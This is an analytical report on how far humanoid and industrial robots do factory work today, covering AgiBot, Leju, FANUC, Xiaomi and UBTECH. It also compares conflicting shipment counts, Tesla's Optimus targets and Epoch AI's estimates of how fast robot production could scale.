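AgiBot has the longest reported unbroken run at a customer's plant. Eight of its robots worked around the clock at Longcheer from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, which relays an interview with the company's managers. The robots loaded and moved materials to within a millimetre. If none of them stopped, they worked 1,152 robot-hours in six days, probably more than the ZhaoFeng fleet did in a year.

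AgiBot's 100 per cent success rate is for telling good products from faulty ones, not for handling them. The company doesn't say how many products the robots checked or how many loads failed. The run lasted six days, which is too short to reveal wear, and AgiBot calls it a validation of a prototype.

### Preparing a robot for a new job

AgiBot's senior vice-president Yao Maoqing said that the first workstation took about four months to set up, while later copies took one to two weeks each. If the company copied one station at a time, eight identical stations would take about six to seven months, compared with 32 months if each took as long as the first.

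The saving applies to repeats of a job that engineers have already solved. JAKA, another Chinese maker, says its wheeled humanoid takes 57 days to prepare for an unfamiliar job, according to UA.News' *China's JAKA Unveils a Wheeled Humanoid and an Industrial Robot*. The time the robot needs to handle one container fell from 105 to 28 seconds, but this depended on engineers on site who worked on that particular job.

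Most maintenance jobs rarely repeat. If a plant had 100 different repair tasks and preparing a robot for each one took 57 days, one engineering team would need more than 15 years to cover them all. Several teams could share the work, and experience with one pump would help with the next. But a robot that needs two months of preparation for each new task is not yet fully general-purpose.

Part of the preparation is collecting data on site. City News Service reports that training in simulation gives a model a score of 30 to 60, and recordings from special training sites raise this to about 80. Only data from the production line, with its oil, changing light and badly placed parts, raise the success rate above 98 per cent. Thousands of examples a week can be collected at a loading station, but almost none from a gearbox that fails once in five years.

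GPT-6's gains from a single demonstration in the laboratory suggest that general AI models might remove much of this need. If a company prepared a robot for an unfamiliar factory job in an afternoon and kept its success rate above 98 per cent, that would be much stronger evidence of generality than handling another 60,000 bearing parts. None of these deployments has reported a comparable result.

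### Mostly loading, carrying and sorting

The jobs that humanoids do at work are much alike.

| Kind of work | Examples | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Loading machines | Leju at ZhaoFeng, Figure 02 at BMW, AgiBot at Longcheer | Production work and trials |
| Carrying containers | Digit at GXO and Toyota, JAKA in car-parts and electronics factories | Paid work |
| Sorting parts | Figure 03 at BMW | Demonstration |
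| Inspection | UBTECH at the carmaker NIO | On-site training |
| Assembly | Hexagon's AEON at BMW in Leipzig | Pilot |
| Maintenance, repair and installation | No documented case found | – |

UBTECH, a Chinese maker, has placed robots in factories run by BYD, Foxconn, Geely and several others, but China Securities Journal (2025) describes their activity there as practical training, and the only place it saw one carry boxes was the company's showroom. *Chinese humanoid robots enter factory for on-site training* (People's Daily Online) reports that a UBTECH robot at NIO checked door locks and tested a seat belt by pulling it out. Inspection is also part of maintenance work, but the robot only uploaded the results, and somebody would still have to replace a faulty belt.

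Two cases involve assembly. AEON, a wheeled humanoid, has worked in high-voltage battery assembly at BMW's Leipzig plant since summer 2026. *BMW Aktie* cites a report of two robots there and notes that BMW has not confirmed whether they have reached regular production, the goal for the end of the year. At a trade fair in Shanghai, JAKA showed one wheeled humanoid delivering an engine unit and another tightening the unit's screws. Many repairs include tightening screws, but JAKA could choose the engine and its position for the demonstration, while a repair robot would first have to find out what was wrong.

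No public report appears to document a general-purpose robot doing maintenance, repair or installation as regular work. The closest is a plan described in Automation World's *Schaeffler Partners with Leju Robotics to Advance Humanoid Robots for Industry* (2026), which lists factory inspection and help with operating equipment among the aims of a partnership between Leju and Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and other machine parts.

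This absence is only limited evidence that humanoids can't do repairs. Companies start with frequent, identical jobs because they can spread the cost of preparation over thousands of repetitions, so they would probably leave repair until late even if robots were fairly good at it. Forecasts for other skilled work are also cautious. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they can assemble wiring harnesses or do welding, painting and polishing in car plants, but it gives no basis for the estimate. Welding and painting matter less here because conventional robots already do both.

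The ZhaoFeng robots work in an industry that a self-supplying robot economy would need. Designers of space factories counted precision bearings among the "vitamin parts" they expected to import. But the robots replace people only in loading the machines that make the bearings, and the factory still needs people to repair those machines and the robots.

### Signed plans compared with robots at work

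The deployments at ZhaoFeng, BMW, Toyota and Longcheer together involved about 31 robots, but companies have announced much larger ones. The British maker Humanoid plans to place an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 robots in Schaeffler's factories by 2032, according to TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. GXO and the American maker Apptronik intend to deploy up to 1,000 over four years, as Robotics & Automation News reported in *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Tesla claims to have more than 1,000 in its own factories, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

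Neither plan commits the customer to the full number. Schaeffler's first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites. Robots will handle boxes at one and undergo a test close to full-scale operation at the other. GXO and Apptronik will begin trials in 2027 and continue only if the robots meet agreed standards for productivity and safety. They hope to start the first deployment in late 2027. To reach 1,000 robots by late 2030, they would then have to add about 28 a month.

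GXO's earlier agreement with Agility began in 2024 with a small fleet, and 17 months later the published result was about 270 totes a day. Robots have improved since then, but an agreement with GXO has not so far led quickly to large numbers.

Humanoid agreed to make Schaeffler its preferred supplier until 2031 for more than half of the joint actuators (the motors and gears that move a robot's joints) in its wheeled robots, and expects to order at least a million. This gives Schaeffler a further reason to sign, because it gains if the humanoid industry grows, even if the robots in its own factories save little money. Schaeffler's wider plan is to have a mid-four-digit number of humanoids in its plants by 2035.

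Renault plans the fastest increase in humanoid robots. Volný reports that the carmaker wants ten at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, although it also says human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable.

Most of the planned work is familiar. GXO lists picking goods, moving cases and totes, packing and sorting. If every robot arrived on time, the plans would greatly increase the evidence on breakdowns and service life, because 1,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would log two million hours annually. The plans would add little to what robots can build unless some of the robots moved on to repairs.

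### What company reports leave out

Robot makers and their customers choose which sites to describe. They announce successful pilots but usually not those that end after three months, so the published cases are probably better than average. The workstations are also unusually suitable for robots. Volný notes that BMW had prepared and supervised the robot's surroundings for its one task, while the people nearby moved between jobs and dealt with problems.

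The most serious omission is the number of human interventions. A person in another building may steer the robot through a difficult moment, and the company can then count the load as a success. The accounts of ZhaoFeng, BMW and Longcheer don't mention whether this happened, and there is no evidence that it did. If each robot failed once every half hour and needed one minute of steering, one operator could in principle assist about 30 robots. The customer would save most of the labour and the success rate might look almost perfect, but the line would stop without the operator.

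Live in the Future argues that robot makers raising money from investors also have a strong incentive to publicise their largest numbers. Leju, for example, was applying to list its shares in Shenzhen in May 2026 (Orient Securities' sponsor's letter, *关于乐聚智能（深圳）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在创业板上市之上市保荐书* (2026)). This incentive makes the unflattering details more credible than the milestones. Neither Leju nor ZhaoFeng gains from a report that the robots take more than twice as long as a worker, and Figure had no need to tell customers that its robot's forearm kept failing.

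## How much human work remains in the most automated plants

Humanoids at work mostly load, carry and sort, but older kinds of machine already make some goods with nobody in the room. Engineers call this lights-out production, because the machines don't need the lights on. The term usually covers plants where people come back in the morning to refill the machines and clear faults. The trade magazine Assembly uses a stricter definition, in which nobody touches the product at any stage. Even then, the plant may stop for people to maintain and repair it. A long unattended run is therefore evidence that machines can operate a plant, but not that they can repair one.

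### Robots that make robots at FANUC

The best-known case is FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, machine tools and their controllers. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) repeats an estimate that FANUC's factory builds 50 robots every 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days. The figure of 50 robots is either old or covers only part of FANUC's production. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the company was making about 8,000 robots a month, or roughly 260 a day, around the time it built its 750,000th.

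The 30-day figure probably dates back to 2002, when, according to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), the company began using "robot cells" that allow 720 hours of continuous unmanned operation. A cell is a small group of machine tools with a robot that loads and unloads them. Running one cell unattended for a month is much easier than running a whole factory that way. If a factory had 100 cells and each needed a person once every 720 hours on average, somebody would have to attend to a cell about every seven hours.

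FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, the company's own account of its plants, mentions long unmanned running, including nights and weekends, only for the machining of parts. The amount of human work in assembly varies by product. Robots do all the work on servo amplifiers, which supply power to motors, from mounting the circuit boards to the final test. They also assemble the tool changers for one of FANUC's machine tools, but people work next to robots to assemble that tool's spindles and the heavy parts of FANUC's plastic-moulding machines. For the robot factory, FANUC describes automatic transport and testing of finished robots but does not explain who assembles them. Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that robots assemble new robots at one factory, but he gave no figure for the people who help.

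The most automated plants have few people on the floor. Tanzawa said that some have only a handful, and that FANUC uses more than 4,000 of its own robots. BLDGBLOG (2010) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek article that put the number at perhaps four people on a floor the size of a football field. Keeping four people there day and night would take about 17 employees working 40-hour weeks. The plant would also need the engineers who, in Tanzawa's account, work behind the scenes and get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong.

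The company as a whole still employed 10,113 people in March 2025. Since 2016 its workforce has grown by 60 per cent and its sales by only 28 per cent. Many of the new employees may work in research, sales or service, so these figures are weak evidence about staffing on the factory floor. They do suggest that a company can automate its production about as far as anyone has and still need more people as it grows.

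FANUC's sheet-metal factory suggests how long the last faults can take to remove. It opened in 2000 to make cabinets for robot controllers, and FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* calls it the company's first attempt at full automation. Robots cut, bent, welded and painted the metal, but minor stoppages in the first building could still be reduced. In a second building, opened in 2011, engineers changed the layout, gave the robots cameras and reduced problems with the robots' cables. When they renewed the first building in 2022, they switched to wireless devices to avoid more cable faults and added machines that clean the dies. Their aim, 22 years after the factory opened, was to run it for long hours "with minimal staff".

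### What ends an unattended run

Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic parts, had been running machines unattended for 18 years when Machine Design described its routine. Operators set up the lathes during the day, check that the first parts are good, and leave enough metal bar in the feeders for the machines to work through the night or the weekend. A robot collects the finished parts, cameras measure them, and the controller adjusts for wear on the cutting tool. If a tool breaks, the system can switch the machine off, or let it continue and keep the suspect parts separate.

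At Fabco-Air, a person still has to come in to fix a stopped machine. In the early years, a stoppage triggered a phone call to an employee, who drove to the plant during the night. Now the operators check an app and decide whether the trip is worthwhile. If the machine would have run out of material in two hours anyway, they stay at home. This works well for Fabco-Air because a fault loses at most a few nights' production on one machine, and somebody will deal with it on Monday.

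Without people, the stopped machines would add up. Suppose one machine in 100 stops each night with a fault it can't clear. In a plant with a day shift, this would hardly matter. If nobody came back, about half of the machines would be stopped after ten weeks, assuming material kept arriving. By comparison, half of the humanoids at ZhaoFeng might stop within 20 minutes if every failed load needed a person.

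Changing a machine over to a new product also used to require people, but the most advanced plants have made clear progress in automating it. In June 2024 FANUC moved the machining of its motor parts into one new factory, described in FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. Machines there do everything from supplying the material to shipping the parts. They also do the set-up jobs of swapping the jaws that hold a workpiece in the lathe and refilling the cutting fluid. FANUC evidently still expects people to spend time inside, since it placed the machines that give off oil mist under the exhaust system to make the air as safe for people as in an ordinary assembly factory.

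Each of these gains came from a device designed for one known task. A jaw changer, for example, can't free a jammed conveyor. Jerry Perez of FANUC's American branch told Machine Design in 2023 that nobody had yet built a system that could turn a maintenance diagram into code for a machine to respond to a fault. He thought it reasonable to expect such systems within a few years. They would help with faults that a machine can correct with its own motors, such as a misaligned tool, but a person or a robot with hands would still have to fix a cracked housing.

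TWI, a British engineering research organisation, notes that there are relatively few unmanned factories, and suggests this may be because people are still the best way to solve problems as they arise. *Assembly* puts more weight on money, saying that the technology often exists but the business case doesn't, especially for assembly work. If that is right, some plants employ people to do work that machines could do. An owner who could replace the last four workers for $10 million, for example, would probably keep them. Staffing figures alone don't show whether a plant keeps people because they solve problems better or because replacing them would cost too much.

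### Phones, chips and haul trucks

Xiaomi's plant in the Changping district of Beijing uses lights-out methods to make smartphones, which are fiddly to assemble. It makes about 10 million a year, or one every 3.15 seconds on average, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. The company had advertised one per second. Each of the plant's 11 lines therefore turns out a phone about every 35 seconds.

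Reports differ on how automated Xiaomi's factory is. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said in a video that New Atlas quoted that "100% of the key processes are automated". SlashGear gives 81 per cent for the whole production line, and Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) attributes only "the majority of the work" to robotic systems. All three can be true if people do the processes that Lei doesn't count as key. SlashGear doesn't specify whether the 81 per cent refers to steps, machines or hours of work. If it refers to hours, a plant that once needed 1,000 workers would still need 190.

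None of these accounts gives the number of staff. According to SlashGear, the remaining staff do jobs that robots can't yet do, such as supervision and maintenance. Tsinghua University (2025) reports that students on a visit saw Xiaomi's equipment and AI "enable automated maintenance", reducing manual oversight. Both accounts can be true if the software detects a fault and alerts a technician. SlashGear lists maintenance alerts among the functions of the factory's software, and neither account describes a machine repairing another machine.

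Xiaomi's factory also depends on a great deal of human work that a count of people on the factory floor would mostly leave out. Before the first phone came off the line, Xiaomi spent 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) on the site, wrote all the factory's software, and built nearly all the packaging equipment itself. Its engineers have to adapt the lines whenever a new model comes out.

Chip factories may be the most important plants for self-sufficiency. SlashGear counts semiconductors and batteries among the most automated industries because their processes are so standardised. If Lee's guess about their staff is right, chip factories too run unattended but need people for repairs, and much of the repair knowledge is unwritten.

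Driverless haul trucks divide the work in mining the same way. Running a truck around the clock would take at least four drivers on 40-hour weeks, and software can do all of their work because the truck follows known routes on a private site. The tyres and engine wear out as before and mechanics replace them, so a mine can lose most of its drivers and still need nearly all of its workshop staff.

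### Who assembles the humanoids

Factories that make humanoids matter more to the question of whether robots can build copies of themselves, but their owners publish a good deal about production speed and very little about staffing. Leju has a line with the manufacturer Dongfang Precision that finishes one robot every 30 minutes. The line has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps, according to Fox News, and can switch between models without a complete shutdown. Fox News does not report how many people work there or whether robots do any of the assembly.

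The pace doesn't show whether people or robots do the work either. With 24 stages in a row and one robot finished every half hour, each stage can take up to 30 minutes, which is enough time for a person with a power screwdriver. A line with one worker at each stage could produce the same figures as a line of robots. Car factories have long run faster than this with people doing much of the final assembly.

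UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the news site Pandaily, describes automated stations that drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners of about 50 kinds. UBTECH's wheeled Cruzr robots unload pallets, pick parts, refill bins and carry things between stations. Finished robots spend over four hours in testing. UBTECH's robots help to build more robots, but they do the same carrying and sorting that humanoids do elsewhere, while special-purpose machines do the fastening. The summary does not give the number of people on the line.

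UBTECH plans to finish a robot every ten minutes. If each robot has 2,000 fasteners, as seems likely, then at five seconds a screw about 17 people would have to work without a break to keep up, so the stations save a lot of labour. The only support so far for the ten-minute pace comes from a simulation and the plant's very recent start-up.

Screws also show how reliable the machines would have to be. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that the Japanese company Yaskawa uses AI-equipped robots to assemble other AI robots at a new factory in Kitakyushu. It says the robots retry a screw when the first attempt fails, which has raised their success rate from 99 to more than 99.9 per cent. In a product with 2,000 fasteners, 99 per cent would mean 20 failures and 99.9 per cent would mean two. At UBTECH's planned pace, a 99.9 per cent success rate would still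 leave a person dealing with a failed screw every five minutes, and only about one robot in seven would be assembled without any failure. Yaskawa's true rate may be better than 99.9 per cent. Its retries show that robots can clear some of their own faults, though this example covers only one very common kind.

FANUC, Yaskawa and UBTECH all use robots to help make robots, but none is described as making them without people. Only one staffing plan for a humanoid factory is available, and it involves a large human workforce. Agility intends to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its factory for Digit, according to Denain and Rivière (2026) in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI. They also use battery and car factories to estimate how many workers it would take to assemble 10 million humanoids a year. Multiplying that number of workers by 2,000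 working hours a year, then dividing by 10 million, gives the hours of human work in each robot.

| Basis | Workers | Robots a year | Hours of work per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFab, if it meets its target | 500 | 10,000 | 100 |
| RoboFab, at 60 per cent of its target | 500 | 6,000 | 167 |
| Very large factories, staffed like battery plants | 40,000 | 10 million | 8 |
| Very large factories, staffed like car plants | 120,000 | 10 million | 24 |

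The lower rows depend on economies of scale that no humanoid maker has yet shown. Denain and Rivière think most of the jobs would not require advanced skills, so companies could train people while the factories were being built. If so, final assembly would be one of the easier jobs to cover by Cotra's test, which is whether an AI system needs experts or anyone who can follow instructions. The hours also exclude labor at the other factories that make the motors, gears and chips.

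### Repairs and the next factory

FANUC's cells are strong evidence that machines can produce steadily for weeks after people have set up production. The remaining work can look small enough for a modest number of general-purpose robots to do. A robot that could refill a feeder, clear a jam and change a broken tool would make many month-long runs much longer, and these chores are frequent enough for engineers to prepare a robot for each.

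Rare failures are harder to eliminate, because the sheet-metal factory's method of designing out faults only works for those that engineers have already seen. A motor in an awkward corner may burn out once in a plant's life. FANUC relies on people for such repairs even more than its factory floors suggest. It has over 2,300 service and support staff worldwide, equal to more than a fifth of its total workforce, who answer calls, visit customers and manage spare parts. FANUC promises to maintain its products for as long as customers use them, so these staff keep old robots running. If robots could do this work reliably, FANUC would have an obvious reason to use them.

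Building a plant takes additional workers. In March 2026, FANUC America (2026) announced an 840,000-square-foot building in Michigan to make more robots. It is due in late 2027, and the company expects it to add 225 jobs. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories for their scenario of 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, or 2,000 for each of 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They assume ordinary human workers and managers throughout, and leave the effect of robots that build factories to later research.

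## How many robots are made and how fast output could grow

The 10 million humanoids a year in Denain and Rivière's scenario is far above present output. Makers shipped just over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market-research firm Counterpoint, as reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). At that pace, shipping 10 million would take about 150 years. But shipments are rising quickly, and that quarter's total was about the same as Counterpoint's count for all of 2025.

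### Humanoids counted since 2024

Most counts of humanoid robots come from market-data firms, and they differ considerably. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives one figure for 2025, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives a different one. Omdia's count appears in China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Marco Wang of Interact Analysis reports his firm's count in *Humanoid robot production surges* (2026). IDC's figure for 2024 can be calculated from the 508 per cent growth rate in BriefGlance's *Unitree Claims 5,500 Humanoid Robots Shipped, Igniting Market Race*.

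Estimates of humanoid robot shipments span a wider range for the first half of 2026. The lowest count is from Smart Analytics Global, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Next are Counterpoint Research (2026), then IDC, reported in IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026), and then Frost & Sullivan, reported in 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026). The highest count is from the Committee of 100, a Chinese industry body, reported in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

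| Period | Humanoids | Counting body | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Fewer than 2,000 | Interact Analysis | Production |
| 2024 | About 3,000 | IDC | Shipments |
| 2025 | About 13,000 | Omdia | Shipments |
| 2025 | About 16,000 | Counterpoint | Installations |
| 2025 | About 16,000 | Epoch AI | Production |
| 2025 | Over 18,000 | IDC | Shipments |
| 2025 | Over 20,000 | Interact Analysis | Production |
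| First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | Smart Analytics Global | Shipments |
| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Counterpoint | Shipments |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | IDC | Shipments |
| First half of 2026 | 36,000 | Frost & Sullivan | Sales |
| First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 | Committee of 100 | Shipments from China only |
| First nine months of 2026 | Over 38,000 | Counterpoint | Shipments |

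Growth is easier to judge from one firm's counts over time than by comparing counts from different firms. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were 3.7 times those in the first half of 2025 according to Smart Analytics Global, nearly 4 times according to Counterpoint and 5.3 times according to IDC. At these rates, output doubles about every six months, or about every five using IDC's figures.

### Why the totals disagree

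The two estimates differ partly because one counts robots produced and the other counts robots delivered. The Chinese maker Unitree reported that in 2025 it produced more than 6,500 humanoids and delivered more than 5,500. If every company had the same ratio, 16,000 deliveries would mean about 19,000 robots produced, so Counterpoint and Interact Analysis may be describing nearly the same market.

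Unitree's figures also exclude its two-armed wheeled robots, whereas Omdia's count of more than 5,100 robots for AgiBot includes wheeled models. AgiBot cited that count in January 2026 as proof that it led the world, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Unitree published its own figures two weeks later. Both companies were working towards stock-market listings, which gave them a reason to claim first place. Omdia had put Unitree's shipments at only about 4,200, as Shen reported in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. Replacing that estimate with Unitree's own figure would raise Omdia's world total from 13,000 to about 14,300.

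For the first half of 2026, IDC and Counterpoint differ mainly in their counts for small makers. IDC counted about 16,000 robots shipped by the five largest companies, and Counterpoint counted about 19,000. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reproduces IDC's list. IDC's total is larger only because it counted about 9,000 robots from all other companies, compared with Counterpoint's 3,000. IDC may have included more of the small, cheap humanoids that companies have begun to sell online to consumers. Frost & Sullivan probably included even more of them, since it counted 11,000 more robots than IDC but put the industry's revenue at $540 million, compared with IDC's $740 million.

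Chinese companies made about 95 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped, and customers in China bought 77.9 per cent. Both percentages come from IDC's data, but they look contradictory in the headlines of Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

### Who buys them

Few of these robots do the kind of work that would narrow the gap. Wang estimates that only about 10 per cent of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world applications, and most of the rest to research, data collection and entertainment. He describes the real-world projects as mostly small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investment or ties between suppliers.

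That share has risen since. By IDC's count, research and education, performances and government data-collection centres took 83.8 per cent of shipments in 2025 and 69 per cent in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research puts a similar group at just over 60 per cent for the same half-year, service and guide work at 19 per cent, manufacturing at 13 per cent and warehousing at 5 per cent. About 4,000 of the 22,000 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses. In December, Counterpoint still described projects there as proofs of concept.

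Smart Analytics Global disagrees, putting "industrial and commercial" applications at more than 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026. TechRepublic doesn't define the commercial category, but it may include robots that companies rent out for shows or put at a reception desk, which would explain most of the difference.

Most of the growth in the third quarter came from service and guide work, according to IT之家. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026. The factory deployments at ZhaoFeng, BMW, Toyota and Longcheer used about 31 in total. UBTECH's share of shipments rose from 4.4 per cent in the first half to 19.8 per cent in the third quarter, helped by a range of lifelike robots that greet visitors and guide tours.

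Counterpoint had expected a faster move into industry. In its report on 2025, it forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car-making would account for 72 per cent of installations in 2027. Its figure for manufacturing and warehousing in early 2026 was 18 per cent, so the share would have to quadruple in about a year. It also forecast a total of more than 100,000 installed humanoids by 2027, which looks easily achievable.

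Even robots built for theme parks could help industry make robots for other jobs later. Their makers gain experience, and the orders pay for factories and for more capacity at parts suppliers. Shipments are therefore better evidence of how many robots industry can make than of what the robots can do.

### Tesla's targets and its output

Tesla has set the largest targets but has built few robots. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that it would produce 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped 150 that year, the South China Morning Post reported. Counterpoint put Tesla's share of installations at around 5 per cent, or roughly 800 robots, which is 16 per cent of Musk's prediction (Gizmochina, 2026). Robots that Tesla kept for its own use might explain the difference between the two estimates,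 because they could count as installed without being shipped to a customer.

On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that production had begun on what it calls its high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It has not published how many robots it has built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Musk told investors that Tesla had installed most of a line able to make a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", as Owens reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026). He aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 all makers worldwide shipped about 1,200 a week, so Tesla's target is about 16 times that rate.

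Parts are one obstacle to increasing output. According to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), Tesla has about 10,000 components and production details to sort out. Unsolved problems include the robot's hands and limits on supplies of rare-earth magnets from China. Musk said on the previous quarter's call (AllMind AI transcript) that no supply chain for Optimus existed and that Tesla had to build one or make the parts itself. In September, Tesla approved Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua as suppliers for mass production.

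Tesla's first robots won't do factory work either. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, 10,000 to 20,000 of them will practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" to produce training data. Musk expects to finish improving the robot's design, reliability and service life by the end of 2027, when he also wants the production line to reach full speed. Pursuing either goal could easily delay the other. Tesla is building a second plant in Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year.

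Other companies' capacity figures need the same caution. Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility's RoboFab makes about 150 to 500 robots a year, against a stated target of 10,000. UBTECH projected that its annual output would reach 10,000 in 2026, but Counterpoint's market-share figures imply that it shipped about 4,100 in the first nine months. AgiBot's claim to have made a total of 20,000 humanoids by September, reported in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), is easier to believe. Omdia's figure for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first three quarters of 2026 add up to about 19,400, though both firms may have relied on what AgiBot told them.

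### Forecasts have risen quickly

Morgan Stanley first expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and, in June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. The bank counts only sales to outside customers, not prototypes or robots that makers use themselves. IDC estimates that buyers in China received more than 19,000 in the first six months, which already exceeds the bank's original forecast for the full year.

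IDC raised its forecast for 2030 by about half within five months. These are the main forecasts for later years.

| Forecaster | Year | Humanoids a year | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2030 | 446,000 | China, outside sales only |
| Smart Analytics Global | 2030 | 500,000 | World |
| IDC, April 2026 | 2030 | Over 510,000 | World |
| IDC, September 2026 | 2030 | Over 750,000 | World |
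| Omdia | 2035 | 2.6 million | World |
| Interact Analysis | 2035 | Over 700,000 | World, real-world applications only |

None of these forecasters is neutral. Morgan Stanley advises investors, and when it raised its forecast in June it also raised its target price for shares in Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker of reducers, from 269 to 464 yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *大摩再度上調大陸人形機器人出貨預期 全年估達5萬台* (2026). IDC offers advice to companies considering entering the market. Smart Analytics Global, Omdia and Interact Analysis sell market research, which is worth more to customers if the industry grows.

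Even the optimistic forecasts assume that growth will slow. Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000 robots in 2026. Shipments would then have to double every 14 months to reach 500,000 in 2030, or every year to reach 750,000. If they kept doubling every six months, they would reach nearly 13 million in 2030.

Wang is more sceptical, though more about how useful the robots will be than about how many will ship. He expects no large-scale commercial take-off until after 2032, and then only if robots become reliable without supervision and pay for themselves. He thinks companies cannot yet build a humanoid that meets both conditions and handles many different tasks. He expects the first truly commercial uses to rely on teleoperation, in dangerous places or where an operator in a cheaper region can steer the robot. Such robots would add to shipments without reducing the need for human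 labour.

Wang's forecast is compatible with very high sales before 2032. If half of the 750,000 robots IDC forecasts for 2030 went to schools, shows and homes, the total would be weak evidence about repair work. But analysts have recently underestimated volume, which is some reason to doubt late dates in general, including Wang's.

### Epoch's study of a faster expansion

Denain and Rivière ask how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would then be almost unlimited, and money would hardly be a constraint. Girish Sastry funded the study with a donation, so it has no obvious commercial interest. They begin with how fast production of each type of robot is growing now.

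| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

For each humanoid, industry made about 36 arms, 1,000 drones and 2,000 wheeled robots. Output on this scale shows that factories can make small motors, batteries and sensors in huge numbers. But these robots add little to what an AI system could repair. Quadrupeds, which companies buy mainly for inspection and security, also add little.

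Extending the trends would put the number of humanoids at about 75 million by 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust that figure because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They also note that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so past sales are weak evidence of demand for robots that do practical work. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable.

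The April 2026 study still gives the humanoid trend some weight. Humanoid output has grown faster than output of many products did at a similar stage, and makers have barely begun to invest in automated lines and better supply chains. First-half counts since then show output still doubling about every six months. The number of robots is no longer tiny, which weakens the first objection a little, but they are still used mainly for shows and research.

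### What happened to output in wartime

To estimate how much faster output could grow if demand surged, Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after earlier shocks. A figure of 2 means production doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
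| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and multiply a robot's current annual growth factor by it. Quadruped output, for example, doubles every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a factor of 3.2 to 5.1, so output would double about every five to seven months. They give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

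For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months and that yearly output reaches about 200,000 by the end of 2027. Doubling every ten months from the third-quarter rate of 64,000 a year would be enough to reach that level. If the surge in demand starts then and lasts three years, the wartime ratios give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

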